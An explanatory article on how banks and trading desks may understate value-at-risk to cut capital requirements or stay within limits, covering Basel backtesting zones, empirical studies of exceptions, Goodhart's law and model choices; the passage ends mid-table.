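# Strategic underreporting of risk by banks and traders near their limits

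## How a bank's own risk figure becomes a limit, and why someone may want it low

Strategic underreporting of risk means reporting less risk than one's own information supports in order to gain from the lower figure. This can happen in banking because large banks measure the risk of their own trading, and supervisors use those measurements to decide how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is funding from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Inside the bank, managers use the same kind of measurement to cap the risk of each trading desk, a team that deals in one type of security or contract. A lower figure therefore lets a bank hold less capital and lets a desk trade more.

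Suppose a desk holds $100 million of shares under a risk limit of $2.5 million. Its measured risk is $2.33 million, so its limit use (measured risk as a share of the limit) is 93%. A client now wants to sell it another $20 million of similar shares, which would raise its measured risk to $2.80 million, above the limit. The desk can refuse the trade, sell or hedge something else, or ask its managers for a higher limit. It can also take the trade and try to lower the measured figure. It might argue for a lower estimate of how much share prices move, or swap some shares for contracts whose losses the measure barely captures. It might also sell shares just before the measurement and buy them back afterwards, or leave part of the position out of the records.

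### What the figure measures

The $2.33 million is a value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated small share of days. Here the share is 1 day in 100, so it is a 99% VaR. Suppose the portfolio's daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1% ($1 million). The loss then exceeds 2.33 standard deviations, or $2.33 million, on 1 day in 100. An exception is a day when the trading loss exceeds the VaR reported for that day. An accurate 99% VaR should produce two or three exceptions in a trading year of 250 days.

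VaR is the loss at which the worst 1% of days begins, so it doesn't measure how bad those days are. Expected shortfall does, because it is the average loss on a stated share of days, counting from the worst. The two measures are close for the share portfolio, which loses an average of $2.34 million on the worst 2.5% of days. They differ more when a portfolio has rare and very large losses.

Apart from the positions, nearly everything that goes into a VaR is an estimate. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, note that the assumed volatilities of assets and the correlations between them can change the result considerably. Honest modellers disagree about both. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, ran standard models on market data from the 1990s and divided the number of exceptions that occurred by the number expected. For the S&P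 500 share index alone, one common method gave ratios from 0.91 to 1.46. VaR figures also fluctuate, sometimes doubling overnight and then falling back, and Daníelsson reports anecdotal evidence that many firms smooth them, for example by updating their correlations only every three months. A firm can have a good reason to do this, such as avoiding daily changes to its portfolio, but the smoothed figure will still be too low whenever markets have just become more volatile.

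### From the figure to required capital

Most of the evidence on underreporting comes from banks under a 1996 rule of the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards for bank regulation. The rule allowed a bank, with its supervisor's approval, to use its own risk model, or internal model, in setting its capital requirement. In outline:

required capital = capital multiplier × 10-day 99% VaR

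The multiplier runs from 3 to 4. Most banks get from a one-day to a ten-day figure by multiplying by the square root of 10, about 3.16. The share portfolio's ten-day VaR is therefore $7.37 million, and its required capital is $22.1 million at a multiplier of 3 or $29.5 million at 4. (The square-root shortcut assumes that returns are normal, independent from day to day and equally volatile throughout. Daníelsson considers all three assumptions false, and thinks that a daily VaR of 1 million could as plausibly mean a ten-day VaR of 1.5 million as one of 6 million.)

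Now suppose the bank enters a volatility of 0.8% when the estimate from its own data is 1%. One-day VaR falls to $1.86 million, and required capital falls by $4.4 million to $17.7 million, even though the bank still holds the same shares.

The rule guards against this through backtesting, which compares reported VaR with the profits and losses that followed. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) has banks count exceptions every quarter over the latest twelve months. The count uses one-day VaR, although capital uses ten-day VaR, because a large bank's positions change too much in ten days for a meaningful comparison. Even one-day trading results include fees, which can mask a bad model, and the results of trades made during the day, which the model never covered. The Committee therefore urges banks to run a second test using the profit or loss they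 would have made had the previous evening's positions stayed unchanged.

The number of exceptions places the bank in a green, yellow or red zone and sets the multiplier.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 100% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% |
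| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | below 0.1% |

In the yellow zone, the increase is presumed to apply, but the bank may try to show that its model is sound. Exceptions have many innocent causes. The Basel Committee lists chance, a sudden rise in volatility, a shift in correlations, a model too coarse for some instruments, and errors such as a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic.

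The Committee chose the increases in the multiplier to bring a faulty model back up to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days imply that VaR covers only 98% of days. Under a normal distribution, the true 99% figure is about 1.14 times the 98% figure, and 1.14 times 3 is roughly 3.4. The higher multiplier therefore corrects the figure more than it fines the bank. A VaR that is 20% too low should produce about eight exceptions a year, which raises the multiplier to 3.75. Required capital then rises from $17.7 million to $22.1 million, the same amount an accurate VaR would have required from the start. The correction may also never come. The Committee calculated that a model covering 97% of days, close to this one, still lands in the green zone 12.8% of the time. The later section on penalties discusses whether such a penalty can deter anyone.

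A successor regime, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), bases model-driven capital on expected shortfall instead of VaR. It also requires backtesting of individual trading desks under the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The European Union is delaying the regime by three years, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expect only a limited number of desks to use internal models.

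### From the bank's capital to the desk's limit

Banks set their own desk limits, but these limits draw on the same scarce capital. *Cross-Asset Limit Allocation of Trading Desks* (Bräuning, Du and Stein, 2026) describes how a bank allots capital to its trading business, which divides it between asset classes such as shares and foreign exchange, and how each asset class divides its part between desks. The data, which US banks file under a law restricting speculative trading, cover 1,114 desks at 16 banks from 2016 to 2023. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point higher, the total of its desks' VaR limits was about 20% higher.

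They also found that limits rarely move. Limits stayed the same in about 84% of desk-months, and any change needs a manager's approval. When limits do change, they tend to follow income divided by VaR. After competitors closed desks in a market, the remaining banks earned more there per dollar of VaR, raised their limits in that market, and cut limits in other asset classes to make room. A desk that wants a higher limit is therefore competing with the bank's other desks, and for a given income, a lower VaR improves its ratio.

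### Four practices, two of them with a false figure

The desk in the example had four ways to shrink its figure. They need different checks, because a test that exposes one can miss another.

| Practice | In the share portfolio | Is the figure false? |
|---|---|---|
| Understating the risk of a given position | The same shares, with volatility entered as 0.8% against the desk's own evidence of 1% | Yes |
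| Choosing positions that the measure misses | Contracts with rare, very large losses in place of some shares | No, though it is a poor guide to the danger |
| Changing positions for the reporting date | $30 million of shares sold the day before and bought back the day after | No, but it holds for that date only |
| Hiding positions | $30 million of shares missing from the records that feed the model | Yes, even if the model is sound |

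From here on, understatement means reporting less risk than the reporter's own information supports. It is strategic when it responds to an incentive. A bank that sincerely believes its 0.8% figure and turns out to be wrong has made a forecasting error. Positions can also be misreported by accident, since the Basel Committee's list of causes includes an overseas office whose positions reach head office incorrectly. The reported number alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. Doing so requires some evidence of what the reporter knew, or a pattern of errors that appears when a low figure benefits the reporter and fades when it does not.

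A bank can keep its reported risk low without lying by choosing positions that the measure misses. Suppose a contract earns $100,000 on 199 days out of 200 and loses $20 million on the remaining day. It loses a little money on average, but its 99% VaR is zero because losses occur on fewer than 1 day in 100. If the contract is added to the share portfolio and its bad day is independent of share prices, the combined VaR rises from $2.33 million to about $2.5 million, while expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of days rises from $2.34 million to about $5.9 million. Daníelsson describes a more deliberate version, in which a bank sells one option and buys another to move losses beyond the point that VaR measures. The bank's expected profit falls and its worst losses grow, yet it is "perfectly within its rights". Daníelsson adds that expected shortfall makes the manoeuvre impossible. That seems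 right as long as the model gives the rare loss its proper probability, but both measures can miss a loss that has never appeared in the model's data.

Window dressing, which means changing positions around a reporting date, also produces a figure that is correct on that date. It works best where a rule uses the figure from a single date, such as the end of a quarter. If managers check a VaR limit every evening, the desk would have to sell its shares every evening, which would actually reduce its overnight risk.

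### Who gains, and when

A bank that understates its risk lowers the capital it is required to hold. A $4.4 million reduction matters little to a bank that already exceeds its requirement comfortably, but a bank close to its minimum would otherwise have to issue shares, perhaps at a poor price, or shrink. Begley and colleagues treat the decision as a trade-off between certain relief now and a possible higher charge later. By the time the charge arrives, the bank may have recovered or new capital may be cheaper to raise, and if prices stay calm the exceptions may never occur. By the same reasoning, the temptation should be weaker where detection is likely, or where the bank expects to be just as short of capital when the penalty falls due. Begley and colleagues report more understatement when capital is scarce, as this reasoning predicts. A bank may also want to look safe to lenders who could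 withdraw their money.

Likewise, the desk gains immediately from a low estimate only when the honest figure would exceed its limit. Suppose the client's $20 million of shares would earn the desk $300,000. Under a limit of $5 million, the desk can take the trade with an honest figure, so a lower one adds nothing that day. Under a limit of $2.5 million, the honest figure of $2.80 million rules the trade out. If the desk estimates volatility at 0.8%, the enlarged position shows a VaR of $2.24 million, and the desk can take the trade and earn the $300,000. The desk may also gain more slowly if managers award limits according to income per dollar of VaR, because understating VaR by 20% raises its score by 25% with no extra income. Bräuning and colleagues study how banks allocate limits but do not look at misreporting, so this last step is an inference from their results.

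A trader's bonus rises with profits, while the bank bears most of a large loss. This encourages risk-shifting, which means taking more risk because someone else bears most of the possible loss. A low risk figure lets the trader keep the position open and still have a chance at the bonus.

These interests can conflict, because a bank's managers may welcome a low figure in the capital calculation but still want to know the true one so they can run the business. A desk or trader who understates risk deceives those managers first and, through them, the supervisor, so the bank has its own reason to police its desks. In most banks a separate risk department runs the model for that purpose, but it still depends on traders for records of their positions and often for prices of rarely traded instruments.

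### Goodhart's law and Daníelsson's corollary

The economist Charles Goodhart met a similar problem at the Bank of England. According to his *Whither Now?* (1997), research at the Bank around 1970 found a stable relation linking the amount of money people held to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending, since it could then steer the money supply through interest rates alone. Within a couple of years, the relation broke down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, though it held up for a narrower measure. Other countries had similar trouble, and the relation almost always failed worst for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

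Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. In his 1997 wording, when a government relies on "a previously observed statistical regularity for control purposes, that regularity will collapse". *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) gives a softer form, in which the regularity "will tend to collapse". The softer form is easier to defend, because VaR can still be informative about most banks even if some understate it.

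Daníelsson derives a corollary for banking: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." He bases it mainly on how markets behave and treats manipulation as a separate problem. Before Russia's financial crisis of 1998, many institutions had fitted similar models to several calm years and worked under similar limits. When volatility jumped, they breached those limits and sold at the same time, which made prices fall further. The models would have failed even if every institution had reported honestly. A cluster of exceptions in a crisis therefore does not, by itself, show that anyone deliberately understated their risk.

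Hennessy and Goodhart model the other route, in which people alter the inputs. An evaluator publishes a formula that gives some input a weight *b*. Each person can shift that input by an amount *a*, at a cost of (*c*/2)*a*². The best shift is *b*/*c*, which moves the score by *b*²/*c*, so people shift an input more when it has more weight and costs less to change. In a VaR model, the volatility estimate is an obvious candidate. An evaluator who knows *c* can calculate the distortion in advance and subtract it. Similarly, a supervisor who knew that every bank understated its VaR by exactly 20% could multiply each figure by 1.25 to recover the true one. But banks with ample capital have little reason to understate their VaR, so a uniform correction would set their capital requirements too high and could still leave a bank that is running out of capital with too low a requirement.

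## Testing reported value-at-risk against later losses

Exceptions can reveal understatement because taking more risk should raise a bank's reported VaR, not its number of exceptions. Suppose the desk in the earlier example doubles its holding to $200 million of shares. Its losses double, but an accurate VaR also doubles, from $2.33 million to $4.65 million, so the loss still exceeds it on 1 day in 100. The same is true if the shares become twice as volatile and the desk updates its estimate. A bank with too many exceptions is running more risk than it reported, whether that risk is high or low.

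The desk that entered a volatility of 0.8% instead of 1% reports a VaR of 0.8 × 2.326 = 1.861 standard deviations. Normally distributed losses exceed that on 3.1% of days, so the expected number of exceptions over a quarter of 63 trading days rises from 0.63 to 1.98.

An honest desk can have the same 3.1% chance of an exception, though, if volatility was 0.8% when it made its estimate and rose to 1% the next morning. More exceptions at times when a low figure benefits the bank would suggest strategic underreporting.

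### More exceptions after capital falls

Begley and colleagues looked for this pattern in the public filings of 41 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. They found usable figures on 99% VaR and quarterly exceptions for 16 commercial banks, which gave them 497 bank-quarters (one bank in one quarter) between 2002 and 2013.

The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models should produce. But the average rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009, then fell to 0.15 in 2010–2013. Going by each bank's average, UBS, Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse had more than half of all exceptions but made up less than a fifth of the bank-quarters. UBS had 25 in a single quarter, which the researchers capped at 13 to keep it from dominating the results.

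For the main test, they compared each bank's equity (shareholders' funds as a share of total assets) at the start of a quarter with its exceptions during that quarter. They adjusted for each bank's average, which removes lasting differences in modelling skill, and for the average of all banks in each quarter, which removes shocks that hit everyone. They also controlled for size, profitability and market volatility. When equity was one standard deviation lower, a bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the quarter, an increase of about twice the sample average. They used equity from the banks' accounts instead of the regulatory capital ratio because a bank can raise that ratio by understating its VaR.

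The 1.17 describes a severe loss of capital. The researchers measured equity in logarithms, and a fall of one standard deviation would take a typical bank in the sample from equity of about 5.6% of assets to 3.4%.

The effect was larger when banks had more to gain from reporting a low VaR. It came entirely from the half of the banks whose VaR was largest relative to their equity in early 2006. It was almost twice as strong after a bank's share price had fallen by at least 5% in the previous quarter, when selling new shares would have been harder. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, one standard deviation less equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions, compared with about one in other quarters. The 2008 estimate is based on only one quarter and at most 16 banks.

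### From extra exceptions to a 20% understatement

Nobody outside the banks could observe how far VaR was understated, so Begley and colleagues worked backwards from the exceptions. They started from a version of their test with fewer controls, which gives 1.28 extra exceptions a quarter:

- A truthful bank has 0.63 exceptions in 63 days, so the low-equity bank has 0.63 + 1.28 = 1.91.
- 1.91 ÷ 63 is a 3.03% chance of an exception each day.
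- A normally distributed loss exceeds 1.88 standard deviations on 3.03% of days.
- An accurate VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, and 1.88 ÷ 2.33 = 0.807, so the reported VaR is 19.3% too low.

The 1.17 from the fuller test gives about 18%. The researchers estimate that these banks needed an average of $1.67 billion in capital against trading risk in 2008, so a one-fifth reduction would have saved the average bank about $330 million.

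This conversion is rough, partly because market returns have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which puts more distance between the 1% loss and the 3% loss. Under a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, one common way to represent such tails, the same 3.03% implies a VaR about 31% too low. The conversion also assumes that the truthful bank has 0.63 exceptions a quarter, whereas banks in calm years had far fewer. If well-capitalised banks normally report more risk than they have, some of the gap between strong and weak banks could come from weak banks removing that safety margin, which lowers their reported VaR without understating their risk.

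### Could weak banks simply have had worse models?

Some banks were less prepared for the financial crisis than others. Their losses exceeded their models' value-at-risk estimates more often, and because they also lost more money, their equity fell. Banks with low equity would then have more of these exceptions even if every bank reported the risk it believed it had.

Begley and colleagues reply that large banks update their models often, so an honest error should not last long. They also reran the test in ways that should weaken the result if stale models caused it. The table shows their estimates as numbers of exceptions, converted using the sample's standard deviation of 1.86 exceptions a quarter.

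| Version of the test | Extra exceptions when equity is one standard deviation lower |
|---|---|
| Main test | 1.17 |
| Without 2007, when volatility first jumped | 1.12 |
| Without the last quarter of 2008 | 0.99 |
| Allowing for the bank's exceptions in the previous quarter | 0.86 |
| Without the whole crisis, mid-2007 to the end of 2009 | 0.04 (indistinguishable from zero) |

Allowing for earlier exceptions is the most useful of these checks, because a bank with a bad model should already have had some. Doing so reduced the effect by only about a quarter. Adjusting for banks' exposure to shares and mortgage securities and for the mix of assets they traded also changed the result little. Separate estimates for each bank had the expected sign in 70% of cases.

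The problem in the last row of the table is harder to dismiss. The researchers found a small effect outside the crisis, but it disappeared when they adjusted for banks' own averages, so their evidence comes from one crisis. That evidence is consistent with banks understating risk only when they are desperate for capital, but also with models failing only in a crisis and failing worst at the weakest banks.

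### The test at the edge of the green zone

Their most direct reply uses the boundary between the green and yellow zones, which lies between four and five exceptions a year. At the start of each quarter, they counted a bank's exceptions over the previous three quarters. A bank with an accurate model should expect roughly one more in the coming quarter. A bank with three exceptions can therefore expect to finish the year in the green zone, which gives it a reason to report cautiously. A bank with four can expect to reach the yellow zone and face its supervisor's questions anyway, so it has less to lose from understating its risk further. Model quality should hardly differ between the two banks, so a sudden jump in later exceptions among banks with four would suggest that incentives had changed.

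Banks in the green group, which had three or fewer earlier exceptions, averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 for banks in the yellow group, which had four to eight. The gap was similar near the boundary, where banks with two or three earlier exceptions averaged 0.50 and banks with four to seven averaged 2.48.

The difference is large, but the yellow group has only 24 observations, against 392 in the green. It could also arise without misreporting, because banks with bad models are more likely to land in the yellow group. Suppose every bank is honest, 90% have accurate models, and 10% have bad models that produce exceptions on 4% of days. Over three quarters, a bank with a bad model has about a 60% chance of landing in the yellow group, compared with about 12% for a bank with an accurate one. Bad models then make up 35% of the yellow group and under 1% of the green.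 In the next quarter, the yellow group would average about 1.3 exceptions and the green group 0.64. The real gap was wider, but the gap in this example would also widen if more banks had bad models or if the bad models were worse.

A sorting effect should grow gradually with the number of earlier exceptions, whereas a change in incentives should produce a jump between three and four. Every yellow count had a higher average than every green count, but with 24 observations spread over five counts, it is hard to tell a jump from a steep slope.

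The researchers also found that low equity mattered more in the yellow group, with a p-value of 0.06, meaning that a difference this large would appear about 6% of the time if there were no real one. When they kept only banks near the boundary, the estimate roughly doubled and the p-value fell to 0.04, but that left only 67 observations for estimating a separate adjustment for each bank and each quarter. They then moved the boundary to false positions at three, five and six exceptions and found no significant effect at any of them. In the full sample, though, the estimates at the false boundaries had the same sign as the one at the true boundary and were about 60% as large, a gap too small to rule out the false boundaries.

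The incentive itself is also somewhat doubtful, because most banks in the green group had few or no earlier exceptions, so one more would not have raised their capital requirement, while a bank already in the yellow zone faces a higher multiplier with each additional exception. The argument assumes that being questioned by a supervisor is a greater burden than holding that extra capital, but the researchers had no measure of that burden. The zone test is consistent with strategic understatement, but the comparison of equity with later exceptions provides more of the support for it.

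### Banks that reported too much risk

Studies of calmer years found instead that banks' VaR was too high. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) examined daily VaR and trading results for six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. An accurate model should produce about five exceptions in 500 days, but only one bank had more than three. At four of the banks, average VaR ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss it was supposed to measure. The exceptions were large, and nearly all occurred between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt.

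Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks. They found two days when losses exceeded reported value-at-risk, where accurate models should have produced 74. They estimated that the banks overstated their value-at-risk by between 19% and 79%, depending on the bank.

Researchers attribute banks' overstatement of value-at-risk (VaR) partly to extreme caution and partly to the way banks add up risks. Suppose one desk has a VaR of $3 million and another has a VaR of $4 million. If their results are independent and normally distributed, the combined VaR is √(3² + 4²) = $5 million, because the two desks rarely have their worst days together. A bank that simply adds the figures reports $7 million, 40% too much.

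Fee income can also reduce the number of exceptions, so a low count doesn't show that a bank reported its risk honestly. Suppose the desk with $100 million of shares also earns a steady $500,000 a day in fees, and the bank includes them in the result it compares with VaR. The shares must now lose more than $2.83 million to cause an exception, which happens on 0.24% of days. If the desk understates its VaR by 20%, the shares must lose more than $2.36 million, which happens on 0.91% of days, still below the 1% expected from an accurate 99% VaR.

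### Models that fell behind the crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, followed five large US banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, the banks' average VaR was about twice the loss it was meant to measure, and most had almost no exceptions. From then on, all five had exceptions on significantly more than 1% of days, and the exceptions came in clusters. Over both periods together, four of the five had an exception rate statistically compatible with 1%. Like the 0.54 average in the other study, this shows that a long-run count can look right even when a model overstates risk at some times and understates it at others.

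The banks' VaR changed too slowly. They estimated it from one to five years of past market data, about three on average, and typically added new data with a lag of about a month. At three of the banks, the figures improved as the crisis went on. At the other two, VaR rose only slowly over the whole period, even though large losses continued. This weakens the argument that honest errors are short-lived, and leaving 2007 out of the data therefore does not remove the effect of stale models.

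O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated VaR themselves from the banks' past trading results. One method, historical simulation, sets VaR at the loss that past results exceeded on 1% of days, and three of the five banks used a version of it. It also produced too many exceptions in the crisis, and these were clustered, even though the researchers had no capital requirement to reduce by underreporting risk. A GARCH model, which gives recent swings more weight and so raises its forecast quickly when markets become volatile, produced fewer exceptions and no clusters, but exceptions still occurred on more than 1% of days. Berkowitz and O'Brien had seen a similar contrast in 1998. During the three turbulent months, their GARCH figures rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%.

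### One account of all three findings

Models that adjust slowly to volatility and include a large safety margin can explain why banks overstated risk in calm years and understated it in the crisis. Suppose a bank reports twice the accurate VaR. Volatility then triples, but the model has so far raised the reported VaR by only 20%. The reported figure is now 2 × 1.2 ÷ 3 = 0.8 of the accurate one. The bank has gone from overstating its risk by 100% to understating it by 20%, without anyone making a dishonest choice.

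Incentives can also explain much of how banks report risk. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggested that banks report too much risk because supervisors raise the multiplier for too many exceptions but impose no penalty for too few. Extra capital is then a kind of insurance, which a bank can afford when capital is plentiful but may give up when it is scarce. Begley and colleagues likewise suggest that banks may have reported so cautiously in the early years because they wanted to stay in the green zone.

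The most plausible explanation is that slow models caused most of the rise in exceptions after 2007 and that some banks short of capital made it worse, either by dropping their safety margin or by reporting less risk than they knew they had. Incentives do not explain why the researchers' own historical simulation also failed in the crisis. But banks with less equity had more exceptions within the same quarter, which slow models would explain only if those banks also had slower models or positions that suffered more. The 20% estimate does not separate dropped safety margins from knowing underreporting. Separating them would require examining choices inside the model, such as which volatility estimate a bank used and when it switched to another.

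### Exception counts in 2025 and 2026

*Goldman chalks up highest VAR breach since pandemic*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net, counts nine exceptions across 34 US banks in the third quarter of 2024. Accurate models should have produced about 21, given 63 trading days and a 1% chance of an exception at each bank each day. So the banks were still reporting too much risk in an ordinary quarter.

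In the second quarter of 2025, panic over new US tariffs brought the number of exceptions to 34, according to *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. If the number of banks was about the same, that is roughly one and a half times what accurate models would produce. In the first quarter of 2020, when Covid-19 reached Western markets, there were 207 exceptions, or about ten times what accurate models would produce. Supervisors largely disregarded them because of the emergency. That was reasonable if the cause was a shock nobody could have forecast. But the evidence that a bank understates its risk is strongest in a crisis, and a bank that expects supervisors to disregard that evidence has less reason to report its risk accurately.

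JPMorgan Chase had two exceptions in each of three successive quarters, ending with the second quarter of 2025. The sixth exception raised its capital multiplier to 3.5, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. The Basel schedule sets the same figure for six exceptions. People familiar with the bank told Global Trading that the increase was automatic. An accurate model would have six or more exceptions in nine months only about 1.2% of the time, so bad luck alone would be an unlikely explanation if the bank had been chosen in advance. But the chance that at least one of 34 banks would have such a run is higher.

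The sizes of these losses do not suggest a modest understatement either. According to *JP Morgan's VAR limits blown twice during haywire Q1*, the first four were 108%, 262%, 154% and 115% of VaR. Under a normal distribution, the average loss on an exception day is about 115% of an accurate VaR and about 121% of one that is 20% too low. Even with that understatement, a loss of 262% would occur less than once in a million days, so a sudden jump in prices is a better explanation for that day.

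Goldman Sachs had two exceptions in the second quarter of 2025, none in the third, and one in the fourth, according to *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4*. Only three US banks had any in the fourth quarter. Goldman had three more in the first quarter of 2026, bringing its total to six over four quarters, and *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* reports that its multiplier rose above 3 for the first time in more than a decade. JPMorgan and Bank of America had two each. Buttle (2026) reports in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* that exceptions at US banks more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that both Bank of America and Goldman received higher multipliers.

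Some banks will reach the yellow zone every year by chance. At the 10.8% chance given earlier, an average of between three and four out of 34 independent banks with accurate models would do so. None of these reports shows that a bank was short of capital or had ignored its own evidence. Without such a finding, a high multiplier does not show that a bank strategically understated its risk.

Rules that took effect in 2013 make it harder for banks to lower their exception counts with fee income, because they must leave fees out of the comparison. JPMorgan Chase does so in its report for the second quarter of 2026, which shows no exceptions and a multiplier back at 3.0. Its model uses only twelve months of market history, and the bank warns that the number of exceptions will differ from the expected number when current volatility differs greatly from the past year's.

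### The odds of catching one bank

Suppose a bank reports honestly for three quarters and then understates its VaR by 20% for one. It stays in the green zone if it has no more than four exceptions over the year. The daily chance of an exception is 3.1% during the 63 days of understatement and 1% on the other 187 days. The expected total is 1.98 + 1.87 = 3.85 exceptions, which is within the green-zone limit.

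The probability that a bank stays in the green zone is a sum over the possible numbers of exceptions in the quarter when it understates its risk. Each term is the probability of that number multiplied by the probability that the accurately reported quarters add few enough exceptions to keep the total in the green zone.

| Exceptions in the understated quarter | Chance of that number | Most the honest quarters can add | Chance that they add no more | Product |
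|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% |
| 1 | 27.4% | 3 | 88.1% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 27.5% | 2 | 71.2% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 1 | 44.1% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0 | 15.3% | 1.3% |
| **Total** | | | | **65.9%** |

If the bank understates its value-at-risk for one quarter, it has about a two-in-three chance of staying in the green zone, compared with 89% if it reports honestly all year. The chance falls to 41% if it understates for two quarters, 22% for three, and 11% for all four.

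The bank is somewhat more likely to leave the green zone than a single count suggests. Each exception stays in the record for a year, so the quarter in which the bank understated its risk enters four successive quarterly counts. Even so, if the bank is honest before and after that quarter, it has about a 47% chance of being green at all four counts. A bank that is honest throughout has only about a 76% chance.

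These figures assume normal returns and independent days. Under the heavier-tailed t distribution used earlier, a 20% understatement raises the daily chance of an exception to only 2.0%, so the bank is harder to catch. If true volatility happens to fall to the 0.8% that the bank entered, the daily chance of an exception returns to 1%, and counting exceptions won't reveal the understatement.

Researchers pool many quarters, so they can detect a pattern that a supervisor would miss at one bank. In 100 independent quarters, accurate models should produce about 63 exceptions, give or take 8, while models whose estimates are 20% too low should produce about 198. But one shock can hit many banks at once, so 100 bank-quarters from a crisis contain much less information than 100 independent quarters. Begley and colleagues suggest that supervisors compare each bank with the average for all banks in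 the same quarter. This would remove much of the effect of the common shock, but an honest bank would still look suspicious if its positions happened to be in the market that moved most.

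## Checking the model and the positions behind a low figure

Counting exceptions takes months of loss data and often misses a bank that understates its VaR for only a quarter or two. A supervisor or risk manager can act sooner by examining how the bank arrived at its figure. The bank may have made modeling choices that lower the figure, and these sometimes show up when other banks measure the same positions. The positions also need checking, because even a model built in good faith can understate the risk of some positions, and a trader can choose those.

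### One portfolio, several defensible figures

This example uses the desk's $100 million of shares again, but now their volatility changes over time. In the first of the last two years, the standard deviation of their daily returns was 1.4%. In the second year it was 0.8% until the final 20 trading days, when it either rose to 1.6% (a volatile month) or fell to 0.5% (a quiet one). The table gives the one-day 99% VaR under four ordinary methods.

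| Method | After a volatile month | After a quiet month |
|---|---|---|
| One year of data, all days weighted equally | $2.07 million | $1.82 million |
| Two years of data, all days weighted equally | $2.73 million | $2.64 million |
| Each day weighted 6% less than the day after it | $3.29 million | $1.40 million |
| One year of data, equal weights, heavier tails | $2.36 million | $2.07 million |

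The top left figure comes from averaging the squared daily volatilities: (230 × 0.8² + 20 × 1.6²) ÷ 250 = 0.794. The square root is 0.89%, and 2.33 times that is 2.07% of the portfolio. The third method puts 71% of the total weight on the last 20 days, so it responds quickly to both rises and falls in volatility. The last method uses the same volatility as the first but replaces the normal distribution with the heavier-tailed t distribution used earlier.

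After a volatile month, two of the four methods put the desk over a limit of $2.5 million. Weighting recent days heavily gives the highest figure after the volatile month and the lowest after the quiet one, so it is not consistently cautious or lax. A desk that always uses the same method has a model with ordinary faults. But a desk that used the first method after the volatile month and the third after the quiet one would report the lowest figure both times, and it could defend each choice on its own.

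Many banks simulate gains and losses instead of calculating VaR from a volatility estimate. In historical simulation, the bank applies each of the past year's daily price moves to today's portfolio and sorts the results. One per cent of 250 days is 2.5 days, so the VaR lies somewhere between the second-worst and third-worst loss. If those losses are $2.6 million and $2.2 million, the bank's choice between them determines whether the desk is within its limit.

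In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws thousands of random scenarios from a distribution the modeller chooses. For plain shares, the result mostly reflects that choice, and is $2.07 million with a normal distribution and $2.36 million with the heavier tails. The method is more useful for options, whose value does not move in proportion to the share price, because it can generate combinations of price moves that did not occur in the past year.

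Converting a one-day figure to a ten-day figure involves another choice. The square-root rule turns $2.07 million into $6.55 million. If each day's return has a correlation of 0.1 with the previous day's, the accurate ten-day figure is $7.17 million, and if the correlation is −0.1, it is $5.99 million. A bank can try to estimate ten-day losses directly, but a year of data contains only 25 non-overlapping ten-day periods.

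*Model Risk of Risk Models* (Daníelsson, James and colleagues, 2014) compared the forecasts of different risk models and found that they are similar in calm periods but differ much more when markets are in distress. This makes a bank's figure harder to check in a crisis, because the range of figures an honest modeller could defend is widest then. A crisis is also when a low figure is likely to be worth most to the bank.

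### What banks choose when equity is low

In *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) found that banks with less capital tend to choose less conservative risk-modelling methods. They also found that banks with a less conservative simulation method report lower market risk while their actual market risk is higher. The detailed estimates below come from their 2024 draft, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova's *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*.

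The researchers read the public reports of 17 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2019, which gave them 728 to 928 bank-quarters, depending on the question. They recorded three choices for each bank and compared reported VaR between banks, or within one bank over time, after adjusting for total assets, profitability and market volatility.

| Choice | Reported VaR, compared with the alternative | Main weakness of the comparison |
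|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation, alone or with other methods | 10% to 35% higher | Banks seldom switch method |
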